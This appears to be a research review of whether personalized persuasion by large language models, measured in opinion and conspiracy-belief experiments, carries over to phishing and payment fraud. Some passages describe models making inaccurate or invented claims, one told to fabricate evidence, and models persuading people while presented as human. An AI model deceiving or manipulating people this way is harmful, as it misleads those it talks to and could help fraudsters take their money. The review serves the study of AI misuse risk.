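# Do gains from personalized AI persuasion carry over to fraud?

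## What would it mean for persuasion results to carry over to fraud?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's opinions in conversation. Researchers have measured this in experiments since 2024, and in some of them models were more persuasive when they had personal data about the listener. Fraud also works by persuading people. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which combines figures from the country's banks and card companies. They tricked victims into sending close to half of that sum themselves.

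Most of the opinion experiments measure what people say they think, but a fraudster needs people to click, install something, give up a password or pay. The experiments therefore may not show how much the models they test could help a fraudster. Transfer is the extent to which a result on one outcome predicts the result on another, in this case how well results on opinions predict results on fraud.

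### An opinion experiment and a phishing test

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used the now-standard design for opinion experiments. Participants rate their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, chat for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the same statements again. A control group also gives ratings but has no persuasive conversation. If the people who talked to the model end at 58 on average and the control group ends at 50, the effect is 8 points. Subtracting the control group's average removes drift in the answers that is unrelated to the model.

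Phishing means messages that pose as legitimate to obtain a click, a password or a payment. Many employers test their own staff with harmless imitations. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed one such programme at a large Californian hospital system, which sent ten different fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. An employee failed by clicking the link. The click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link, ran from 1–2% for the dullest emails to about 30% for the most effective. (Studies differ on whether messages that never arrived count in that share.)

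The two designs have little in common. Participants in the opinion experiment agree to a conversation, are paid for it, and give it their full attention, while the employee in the phishing test gets one email in the middle of a working day and never rates anything. A phishing test also has no real equivalent of the untreated control group, because someone who receives no email cannot click on it. Researchers have to compare one message with another, such as a personalized email with a generic one.

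### What counts as personalization

Personalization is fitting a message or conversation to facts about one person. Experimenters have used the word for at least three rather different things.

Demographic data, such as age, gender, party and ideology, is the most familiar kind. A model can use it to guess which argument will appeal to someone, but this can backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of charity appeals, found that messages tailored to the wrong demographic group did worse than untailored messages.

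Other experiments give the model the person's own stated reasons. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to write down why they held their opinion, then put that text and the starting score into the model's instructions. The model could then answer the person's actual objection instead of guessing at it. A fraudster who opens with a cold email rarely has such information, although a long chat may reveal it.

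Phishing researchers mostly mean facts about work and contacts. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had a model write emails from four growing sets of facts:

1. the recipient's employer;
2. the same, plus name and job title;
3. the same, plus job duties;
4. the same, plus a coworker's name and a project the two share.

Such facts support the pretext, the cover story that makes a fraudulent request seem normal. A coworker's name, if correct, makes the sender look like someone the recipient would expect to hear from, but it doesn't improve an argument. A finding that personal data helps in a debate about tax policy therefore concerns a different use of data from the one in most targeted phishing.

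### From an opinion to a payment

An opinion outcome is what a person says they believe or support, while a behavioural outcome is something they do. Several steps separate a changed rating from an emptied bank account, and they differ most in how much the person gives up by taking them.

A person loses nothing by changing an opinion or stating an intention, and can change the opinion back the next day. Participants in Francia and colleagues' study chose whether they would open a link, investigate, delete the email or report it, but they knew that the emails were simulations and no link was live.

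The next kind of outcome is a small real action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address and accepting updates from the organization behind the petition. They also asked people to donate from a bonus of a few pounds. These behavioural outcomes are a large advance on ratings, but participants risked at most some unwanted email and the loss of a small bonus.

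A click takes a second and often does no damage unless the person then does something else, though some malicious pages start a download as soon as they open. Disclosing a password or a one-time passcode is more serious, but the loss comes later, when the criminal uses it. In the UK, the average loss when a criminal shopped remotely with stolen card details was £132 per case in 2025, and banks refund almost all card fraud victims. Losses are larger when victims send the money themselves. UK Finance counted 248,070 such cases, with losses of £576.4 million, or roughly £2,300 per case. Banks now have to reimburse many of these victims too, so the final loss is often lower, but a person deciding whether to send the money still puts that sum at risk.

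Many people who start responding to a phishing email stop before giving away a password. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to the staff of an American university. Recipients opened 35% of them, clicked in 12% and submitted credentials in 3%. Not every campaign tracked opening or asked for a password, so these percentages cover partly different sets of emails and give only a rough idea of how many people stopped at each step. Still, a click rate is probably several times the share of recipients who would have entered a password. For this reason, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, counted "dangerous actions" separately from clicks among more than 14,000 employees of one company. These actions included submitting credentials and enabling macros, the small programs inside a document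 that can install malicious software.

Researchers cannot ethically take participants' savings, but they can measure a proxy outcome, a harmless action that stands in for the harmful one. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) let participants stake a small bonus, about a pound or a dollar, on an investment strategy they had just discussed with a model, or give up bonus money for a trial of a food supplement. The funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers explained afterwards. This proxy measures willingness to part with money on a model's advice, but people may not treat a bonus they have just received the way they treat their own savings. Every proxy differs from the real outcome in some such way.

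### Which frauds need a persuaded victim

Plenty of fraud requires no persuasion. For example, a thief who steals a new bank card from a shared letterbox never has to speak to the owner. Persuasion research doesn't apply to that kind of theft, so it helps to know how much fraud it could apply to.

Official categories partly separate fraud that depends on persuading the victim from fraud that doesn't. UK Finance distinguishes authorised fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending them money, from unauthorised fraud, in which a third party makes the transaction. In *Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning*, Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon (2024) make a similar distinction among complaints to the American consumer finance regulator. In a scam the victim authorizes the transaction, while in other fraud the criminal does, for example with stolen credentials.

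Some cases fall between authorized and unauthorized fraud. In an example from the Federal Reserve's *Using the FraudClassifier and ScamClassifier Models Together*, a man named Zack gets a text that seems to come from his bank, follows the link and enters his online banking details. He later finds payments he never made. He did not authorize them, but they could not have happened without his help. The Federal Reserve counts this as a scam because its definition, in *About the ScamClassifier Model*, covers victims who let a criminal into the account as well as victims who pay. British statistics include cases where criminals talk cardholders into revealing passcodes among 3.81 million unauthorized cases worth £703.4 million, so some unknown part of that total also began with a persuaded victim.

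Defining the category by what the victim does avoids the problem. Fraud compliance means doing what a deceiver asks, to one's own detriment, because of a false belief the deceiver created. This covers Zack and a retiree who wires money to a fake investment fund. It excludes the letterbox and most of what happens in an opinion experiment, where a model may well change someone's mind with true facts and the listener loses nothing by agreeing.

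Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, describe three stages of complying with a fraud: the target finds the offer plausible, responds to it, and then loses money or something else of value. A rating on a scale at best resembles the first stage, and a click is an early form of the second.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

Results in this field are reported in two units that are easy to misread. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a click rate that goes from 10% to 15% has risen by five percentage points (and by half of its original value).

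Points on an opinion scale differ from percentage points, although papers often use the same abbreviation for both. A 10-point effect on an opinion scale means that the average rating moved by 10 on a scale of 100. Everyone may have shifted a little, or a few people a lot, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. A 10-point effect on a click rate means that ten more people in every hundred clicked.

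Some experiments, including Akbulut and colleagues', report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or *p* / (1 − *p*). An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no difference. If half of the control group signs a petition, the odds are 1 to 1, and an odds ratio of 2 raises them to 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance. If only 1% of the control group sends money to a stranger, the odds are 1 to 99, and the same odds ratio raises them to 2 to 99, which is just under 2%. In general, an odds ratio *R* changes a starting chance *p* to *Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*).

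| Starting rate | Rate after an odds ratio of 2 | Gain in percentage points | New rate divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 1.11 |

An odds ratio of 2 means roughly "twice as likely" only when the event is rare. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, a methods paper on medical trials, puts the cutoff for "rare" at about 10% and gives the example of a drug that raises survival from 70% to 85%. The odds ratio is 2.4, but a patient on the drug is only 1.2 times as likely to survive.

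Percentage points and odds ratios can both mislead about fraud. An increase of one percentage point looks small next to the shifts in opinion experiments, but it gives a criminal who sends 100,000 messages a thousand more victims. In the other direction, an odds ratio of 2 from a petition doesn't show that fraud by bank transfer will double, because that conclusion assumes the effect carries over, which is what this report is trying to find out.

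### Three claims about transfer

When somebody says that persuasion results carry over to fraud, they may have any of these in mind:

1. A model that can change opinions can also obtain compliance.
2. The methods that change opinions most also obtain the most compliance.
3. Personal data adds to compliance about as much as it adds to opinion change.

The claim that a persuasive model can obtain compliance is the easiest to support, because a single good experiment with a behavioural outcome would provide much of the evidence needed. It is also the least informative, because even a dull phishing email gets clicks from one or two people in a hundred, with no conversation and no language model. The claim worth testing is that the model obtains more compliance than a fraudster would get without it.

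The claim about methods needs more data. Researchers have to test several models, or several ways of instructing them, measure opinions and actions for each, and check whether they rank in the same order on both. The claim could be false even if models are good at changing both opinions and actions. For example, if one style of argument moves opinions by 12 points and another by 4, but each raises petition signing by 15, ranking the styles by opinion change would not help predict which is more dangerous. Most studies of what makes a model persuasive have measured only opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues warned in their petition study that comparisons based on opinions may generalize poorly to behaviour.

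Testing whether the gains from personal data carry over to fraud requires comparing personalized and generic versions for both opinion change and compliance. Because these outcomes have different units, proportions make a fairer comparison than points. If a generic conversation moves opinions by 10 points and a personalized one by 11, personal data increased the effect by a tenth. If that gain carried over, a 10% click rate would rise to about 11%. If the click rate stayed at 10%, the opinion result would have overstated the danger from personal data, and if it rose to 15%, the opinion result would have understated it. Either could happen. A real coworker's name can make a false sender more believable in a way that it can't strengthen an argument about taxes, but the name of a coworker who left last year can reveal the fraud.

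## How much does personal data help a model change opinions?

Anyone judging whether the gain from personal data carries over to fraud first needs to know how large that gain is for opinions. The most often quoted figure, 81.2%, comes from a careful experiment that compared a model that had personal data with human debaters who had none. The figure therefore combines the benefit of the data with any advantage the model had without it. Researchers who compared the same model with and without the data mostly found much smaller gains or none.

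### GPT-4 against human debaters

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate political and social questions online between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant faced either another participant or GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and did not know which. The experiment varied three things at once:

- whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4;
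- whether the opponent received personal data about the participant;
- whether the topic was one on which Americans hold weak, moderate or strong opinions.

That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. (A debate between two humans uses up two participants, which is why 600 debates needed 900 people.)

The personal data were each participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, collected in a short survey. Human opponents in the personalized conditions could read these six facts. GPT-4 received them in its prompt, with an instruction to use them "astutely" to find arguments that would convince that participant.

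Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. The platform then randomly assigned them a side to argue. They had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated the proposition again. Salvi and colleagues reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. They estimated the odds that a participant's final rating was above any given point on the scale, adjusting for the starting rating.

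Those odds were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with personal data than against a human without it. The 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the results, ran from 26.0% to 160.7%. Against GPT-4 without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher than the human baseline, but the interval ran from −16.2% to +77.3%, so it may have been no more persuasive than a person. Against humans with the data, the odds were 15.7% lower than against humans without it, though that interval also includes zero. Humans may have had too little time to use the data, since they had to read it while being timed.

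News reports often express the same result as 64.4%. An increase of 81.2% in the odds is an odds ratio of 1.812, and dividing that by 2.812 (the ratio plus one) gives a probability of 0.644. In comparisons between someone who debated the personalized GPT-4 and someone who debated a human, when one opponent was more persuasive, it was the model 64.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Gizmodo wrongly reported that the model was "64.4% more persuasive" than humans.

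On a simpler analysis of averages, participants moved 0.36 of a step further towards their opponent's side when debating personalized GPT-4 than when debating a human. The ends of the scale are four steps apart, so this equals about 9 points out of 100. But the human baseline was unusually weak. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to end up closer to the side they had argued themselves. Part of the 9-point difference therefore comes from participants moving away from their human opponents' side.

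### The same model with and without the data

Isolating the effect of personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. GPT-4's odds ratio against humans was 1.812 with the data and 1.219 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.49, so the data raised the odds by roughly 49%, if the estimate is right.

The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data may well not be real. The original article reported it as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error and changed the value to 0.07. If the data made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers conventionally want less than 5%. The corrected estimate is +48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Salvi and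 colleagues now write that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an advantage, and they point to the small groups, with only 150 people debating GPT-4 in each condition.

The intervals for the personalized and generic models overlap a lot, so the results don't clearly show that personal data made the difference. Readers can easily conclude that it did, because only the personalized model clearly beat humans, but comparing each model with humans doesn't test whether the models differ from each other. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared in October, repeats the mistake after it had been corrected. It describes a consensus on the "decisive role" of personalization and cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. The description of the figure is literally true, because the human debaters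 had no data, but it attributes the whole gap between a model and a person to personalization.

Studies of political microtargeting, which fits campaign messages to individual voters, make the direct comparison with many more people. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, from age and occupation to party and religion. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues, such as support for NATO. Participants read a message fitted to their own details, one fitted to the wrong details, a generic one, or, in the control group, nothing.

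The generic messages moved support by 6.20 points and the correctly fitted ones by 4.83. The gap could easily be chance (P = 0.23), but if personal data helped, the fitted messages should have done better. On two of the four issues, the generic message did significantly better. Giving GPT-4 more facts made no clear difference either. Messages fitted to nine facts worked about as well as messages fitted to one.

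*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported two further experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. The model always argued against the participant's own position. Almost every approach shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and a single message customized to the reader's traits and beliefs did about as well as a generic one. When the researchers had a model summarize each message in one sentence, the summaries of customized and generic messages looked much alike, so GPT-4 had changed the presentation for each reader but kept roughly the same argument.

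Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test, in the UK, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They supplied personal data in three ways. First, they put the participant's starting rating and reasons into the model's instructions. Second, they trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal data. This data now included facts such as age, gender, education, ideology and party, as well as the person's reasons. Third, they built a reward model, another model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The system wrote at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model used the participant's data to pick one.

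Across all of these, personal data added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it, a gain of 5%. The separate estimates for each study and method ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 points. The most precise one, from about 25,600 conversations with GPT-4o, was +0.62.

The effect is real, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that small effects can matter when a system reaches millions of people. This effect is also much too small for any of the earlier experiments to have detected.

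### Messages fitted to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports the results most favourable to personalization. In seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total, GPT-3 and ChatGPT tailored ads and political appeals to people's personalities, moral values or ways of pursuing goals, rather than to their demographics.

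In a typical test by Matz and colleagues, participants saw two AI-written iPhone ads side by side, one meant to suit an extraverted, enthusiastic person and the other a reserved, quiet person. Participants said which ad was more effective, and the more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the ad for extraverts. The researchers ran 33 tests of this general kind, across several products and traits. Thirty came out in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Tailoring to extraversion and openness to experience worked fairly reliably, while tailoring to agreeableness never did. Knowing that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities made little difference to participants' responses.

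Most of these tests show that people prefer an ad written for someone like them to one written for someone unlike them. A generic ad might have done as well as the matched one. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this, and their last study addresses it. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, had ChatGPT write an ad around each person's most distinctive trait, and asked participants to rate both that ad and a generic one.

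The personalized ad for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who saw it first, and they said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The gains for Nike sneakers were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Matz and colleagues suggest that a city break gives a model more to adapt than sneakers do, because an ad can promote nightlife to one person and museums to another.

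Nobody paid for a trip, though, and a rating of an ad is a weaker outcome than a change of opinion, because people can find a message well made without changing their minds. In a preregistered study by the same group, which showed each person only one version, matching raised ratings of the message but had no detectable effect on how much money people said they would spend or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has the same limitation. It reports that real Facebook political ads seemed more persuasive to people whose openness matched the ad's, in samples of 440 and 804, but the outcome is again how persuasive the ad seemed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a more recent paper on persuasion by chatbots, treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes for this reason.

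### What moves opinions more than personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several other ways to make a model more persuasive in the same experiments, so the effects can be compared on one scale. In the table, "post-training" means the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text.

| Change | Effect before, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.43 |
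| Ten times the computing power in initial training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version (different post-training) | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.60 |

Most of the effective changes seem to have increased the number of factual claims the models made. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on a theory of persuasion, and counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The instruction to present facts and evidence produced the most claims and the largest shifts in opinion. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness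 between conditions. At that rate, personal data shifted opinions about as much as one and a half additional claims.

Two of the weaker strategies also involved adapting to the listener. In moral reframing, the model ties its case to the listener's values. In deep canvassing, it draws out the person's views before it argues. Moral reframing did 0.78 points worse than an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and deep canvassing did 1.53 points worse. Current models may be bad at these techniques, but the result fits with the small gain from personal data.

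The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so some other feature of fact-heavy replies could explain part of their persuasive effect. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

The claims also didn't have to be true to persuade people. With the information instruction, 62% of the claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But making claims false didn't seem to help. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open-source model to make up its evidence, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction. This is only mildly reassuring about fraud, which usually depends on one specific false belief, such as that the caller works for the bank, rather than on a long list of invented statistics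 about housing policy.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the conditions that combined the most effective model, instructions, training and data, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A chatbot can therefore be very persuasive, but personal data adds little to its persuasiveness.

### Why the results disagree

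The studies asked related questions in quite different ways.

| Study | What the model knew | Format | Main comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Ten-minute debate | Human debater | Agreement, 1 to 5 |
| Matz and colleagues | Usually one psychological trait | Ad or short appeal | Mismatched message; generic ad in one study | Rating of the message, stated willingness to pay |
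| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | 200-word message | Generic message | Support for a policy |
| Argyle and colleagues | Traits and beliefs from a survey | Single message | Generic message | Policy attitudes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes demographics too | Nine-minute chat | Same model without the data | Agreement, 0 to 100 |

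The comparison group probably matters most. Hackenburg and Margetts' messages moved support by 4.83 points with the correct personal details, 3.12 with the wrong details, and 6.20 with no personalization. Correct details therefore did 1.7 points better than wrong ones but 1.4 points worse than the generic message, though neither difference is statistically significant. A study that compared only correct with wrong details could find a benefit from personalization even if the generic message worked best. The charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* show a milder version of this problem. Messages with the right profile did better than those with the wrong one in both studies, but beat generic messages in only one.

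The type of data matters too. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that when GPT-4 is given demographic facts, it may write for the average member of a group and so produce stereotypes that put real members off. A person's own reasons for an opinion should be more useful, but the gain from using them in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was still under a point. None of the five studies gave the model the facts about work and contacts that targeted phishing mostly uses.

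Personal data could help a model more or less in a conversation than in a single message. A model that talks to someone for several minutes has more chances to use the data, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected personalization to help more in a dialogue. On the other hand, the person's replies reveal a lot even to a model that started with no data. By the third turn the person may have stated their main objection, and a file that contains the same objection then adds little. This would explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found such a small gain even with good data. It would also mean that their comparison measures the benefit of having information in advance, and the total benefit of information about the listener could be greater.

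In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants had to argue a side for ten minutes and GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had little chance to learn about them. Having six facts about each participant in advance might therefore have helped it more than it would in other conversations. GPT-4's writing style hardly differed with and without the data, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personalized version raised different points.

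The studies also differ in statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The standard errors in Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement imply that final ratings had a standard deviation of about 16 points after adjustment for starting opinions. With that much variation, a study needs roughly 22,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Salvi and colleagues had 150 people in each group, and Hackenburg and Margetts had about 1,400 in the group that received the generic message.

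Argyle and colleagues describe their design as well powered, and for their purpose it was, since it could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points. But their messages moved opinions by only 2.5 to 4 points, so personal data would have had to make a message about 40% to 60% more effective for the study to reliably detect the gain. A gain of 5% would have been too small to detect. Their result is therefore good evidence that customization doesn't greatly increase a message's effect, but almost no evidence about whether it helps slightly.

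Significant results from small experiments also tend to overstate the effect, because an experiment with 150 people per group can reach significance only if its estimate is large.

### Meta-analyses and newer models

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies comparing models with human persuaders and found practically no difference overall. It couldn't estimate the effect of personal data, because only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly personalized its messages. The nearest thing to a pooled estimate of that effect is the average that Hackenburg and colleagues calculated across their own three experiments. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes the literature as divided between some successes for tailored messages and large studies that find tailoring adds little to a strong generic prompt.

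All the direct comparisons used models that are now old. Matz and colleagues used GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5. Hackenburg and Margetts generated their messages with GPT-4 in July 2023, while Salvi and colleagues and Argyle and colleagues used it between late 2023 and May 2024. The newest models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. As of December 2026, the evidence is several generations behind the best available models, a gap of about one and a half to more than three years.

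Newer experiments use newer models but don't fill this gap. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (August 2026) ran its conversations on GPT-5.6 Terra. It reused the information instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues and tested whether people resist persuasion when the chatbot discloses its aim. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* collected personal profiles but personalized messages the same way in every model condition, so it has no generic messages for comparison.

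Newer models are probably more persuasive overall, but the 2025 experiments give only a faint hint that they also benefit more from personal data. Without special training for persuasion, open-source models gained 0.06 and 0.25 points from the data in two comparisons. The changes for commercial models were −0.06, 0.62, −0.20 and 0.77 points in four comparisons. The two clearest gains came from commercial models, but there is no steady trend. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with their critics that one null result with one model and one prompt doesn't prove that personalization fails, and they had already said that the result might be a lower bound for what later models could do.

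### A range for the gain

When a model argues about politics in conversation, the best estimate is that personal data adds 0.43 points to an 8.5-point change in opinion, a gain of 5%. The interval around that estimate is about 3% to 8%.

That interval accounts for chance, but not for differences such as a better model, a single message instead of a chat, or more useful data. A fairer range for the gain from personal data alone is zero to about one point on a 100-point scale, or up to roughly a tenth of the model's effect without the data. The top of this range is close to the largest single estimate in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 0.94 points. Hackenburg and Margetts' result is also consistent with this range, since their P value implies an interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points for the difference between tailored and generic messages.

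The 49% from Salvi and colleagues is compatible with the British gain of 0.43 points. With a standard deviation of 16, that gain is 0.027 standard deviations. Multiplying this by 1.81 and taking the exponential gives an approximate odds ratio of 1.05, which is within the corrected interval of 0.97 to 2.28 from their debate experiment. The interval also allows a much larger gain, and someone who thinks that debates are special could reasonably still expect one. But one imprecise estimate from 300 people shouldn't outweigh a precise one from tens of thousands.

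The ad for Rome may lie outside the range. It shows that tailoring what is offered to a person can have more effect than tailoring an argument. A fraudster who invents an investment or a romantic partner can also tailor what they offer.

If personal data increased phishing clicks by the same proportion as it increases opinion change, a 10% click rate would rise to about 10.5%, or about 11% at the top of the range.

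## What do the conspiracy-belief dialogues add?

The political experiments mostly gave a model facts about its listener before the conversation began. In the conspiracy-belief experiments, people who believed a conspiracy theory explained why, and a model responded to their reasons. Beliefs shifted a lot in these conversations without any demographic targeting. A fraudster could use the same method without buying or stealing personal data, because the target provides the information in their replies.

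### How the dialogues worked

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence for it. A model condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then tried over three rounds to talk the participant out of the theory, using counterevidence chosen to address that person's reasons. For example, if someone cited the waving flag as proof that the moon landing was faked, a model could reply that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

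Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, even among people who held it firmly, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation did not cover also fell. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) reports that, after the conversation, people were also more inclined to unfollow accounts that promote the theory and to challenge others who believe it. These were only stated intentions, and nobody checked whether people actually unfollowed any accounts.

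*Science* later flagged problems with the study in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size, and in September 2026 they released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding looks solid, but its size is easy to overstate, because most participants still believed their theory afterwards, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief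 in conspiracy theories*.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) examined why the conversations worked. They repeated the procedure with GPT-4 and 1,290 believers, changing one feature of the conversation for each group.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
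| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the model to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the model to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence clearly weakened the effect. Under the ban, the model's replies still described the theory as false, but they relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as requests to think of the victims of 9/11. The ban removed facts, sources and precise claims at once, so the experiment can't show which of these losses weakened the effect.

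Rapport seems to have contributed little. The model instructed to inform did much less to build rapport than the ordinary one, yet it was about as persuasive. Across conversations, larger changes in belief went with more evidence but not with more rapport. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so it could have missed a smaller contribution.

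A second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 believers, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. Among people who had the full conversation and started above the midpoint of the belief scale, 23% ended below it.

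Other researchers tested whether people change their minds because they think a machine is neutral. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no detectable difference between the two labels. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that the label did matter for theories about COVID-19. Confidence in those theories fell by 7.9 points relative to a control group when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 when they thought the AI was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

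Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, so excluding them could have inflated the advantage of the human label. Boissin and colleagues got the same null result with and without the doubters. Neither experiment suggests that a model is less persuasive when presented as a person, as a fraudster's model normally would be.

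Suspicion can still make a model less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased. In pooled data from three of the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust.

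### How much of the effect comes from tailoring?

The 20% fall is the effect of a tailored conversation compared with an irrelevant one, so it doesn't isolate the gain from tailoring. To measure that gain, researchers would need a model that argues against the participant's theory without knowing their reasons for believing it, and neither the 2024 study nor *Just the Facts* included one.

The closest substitute comes from experiments on conspiracy theories about very recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes the first, which tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The second followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants discussed their theory with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini models, while others read a fact sheet with 15 sourced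 pieces of information about the event. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, in New Atlas, reports that the chatbot lowered belief by about seven points compared with an unrelated chat, and was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. This implies that the fact sheet lowered belief by only about one point.

Tailoring was only one of several differences between the chatbot and the fact sheet, which was static, couldn't answer questions, and might not have mentioned the participant's theory at all. The generic model in the British political experiments, where personal data added 5%, had none of these limitations. The much larger gain here is consistent with that result if most of the benefit comes from addressing what the person actually thinks, and little comes from knowing it in advance.

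For fraud, this would make a model that can reply to its target more dangerous than the amount of personal data it starts with suggests. Personal data would also be more useful in a single message, where the target has no chance to reveal anything first, than in a conversation.

### Models that argue for false beliefs

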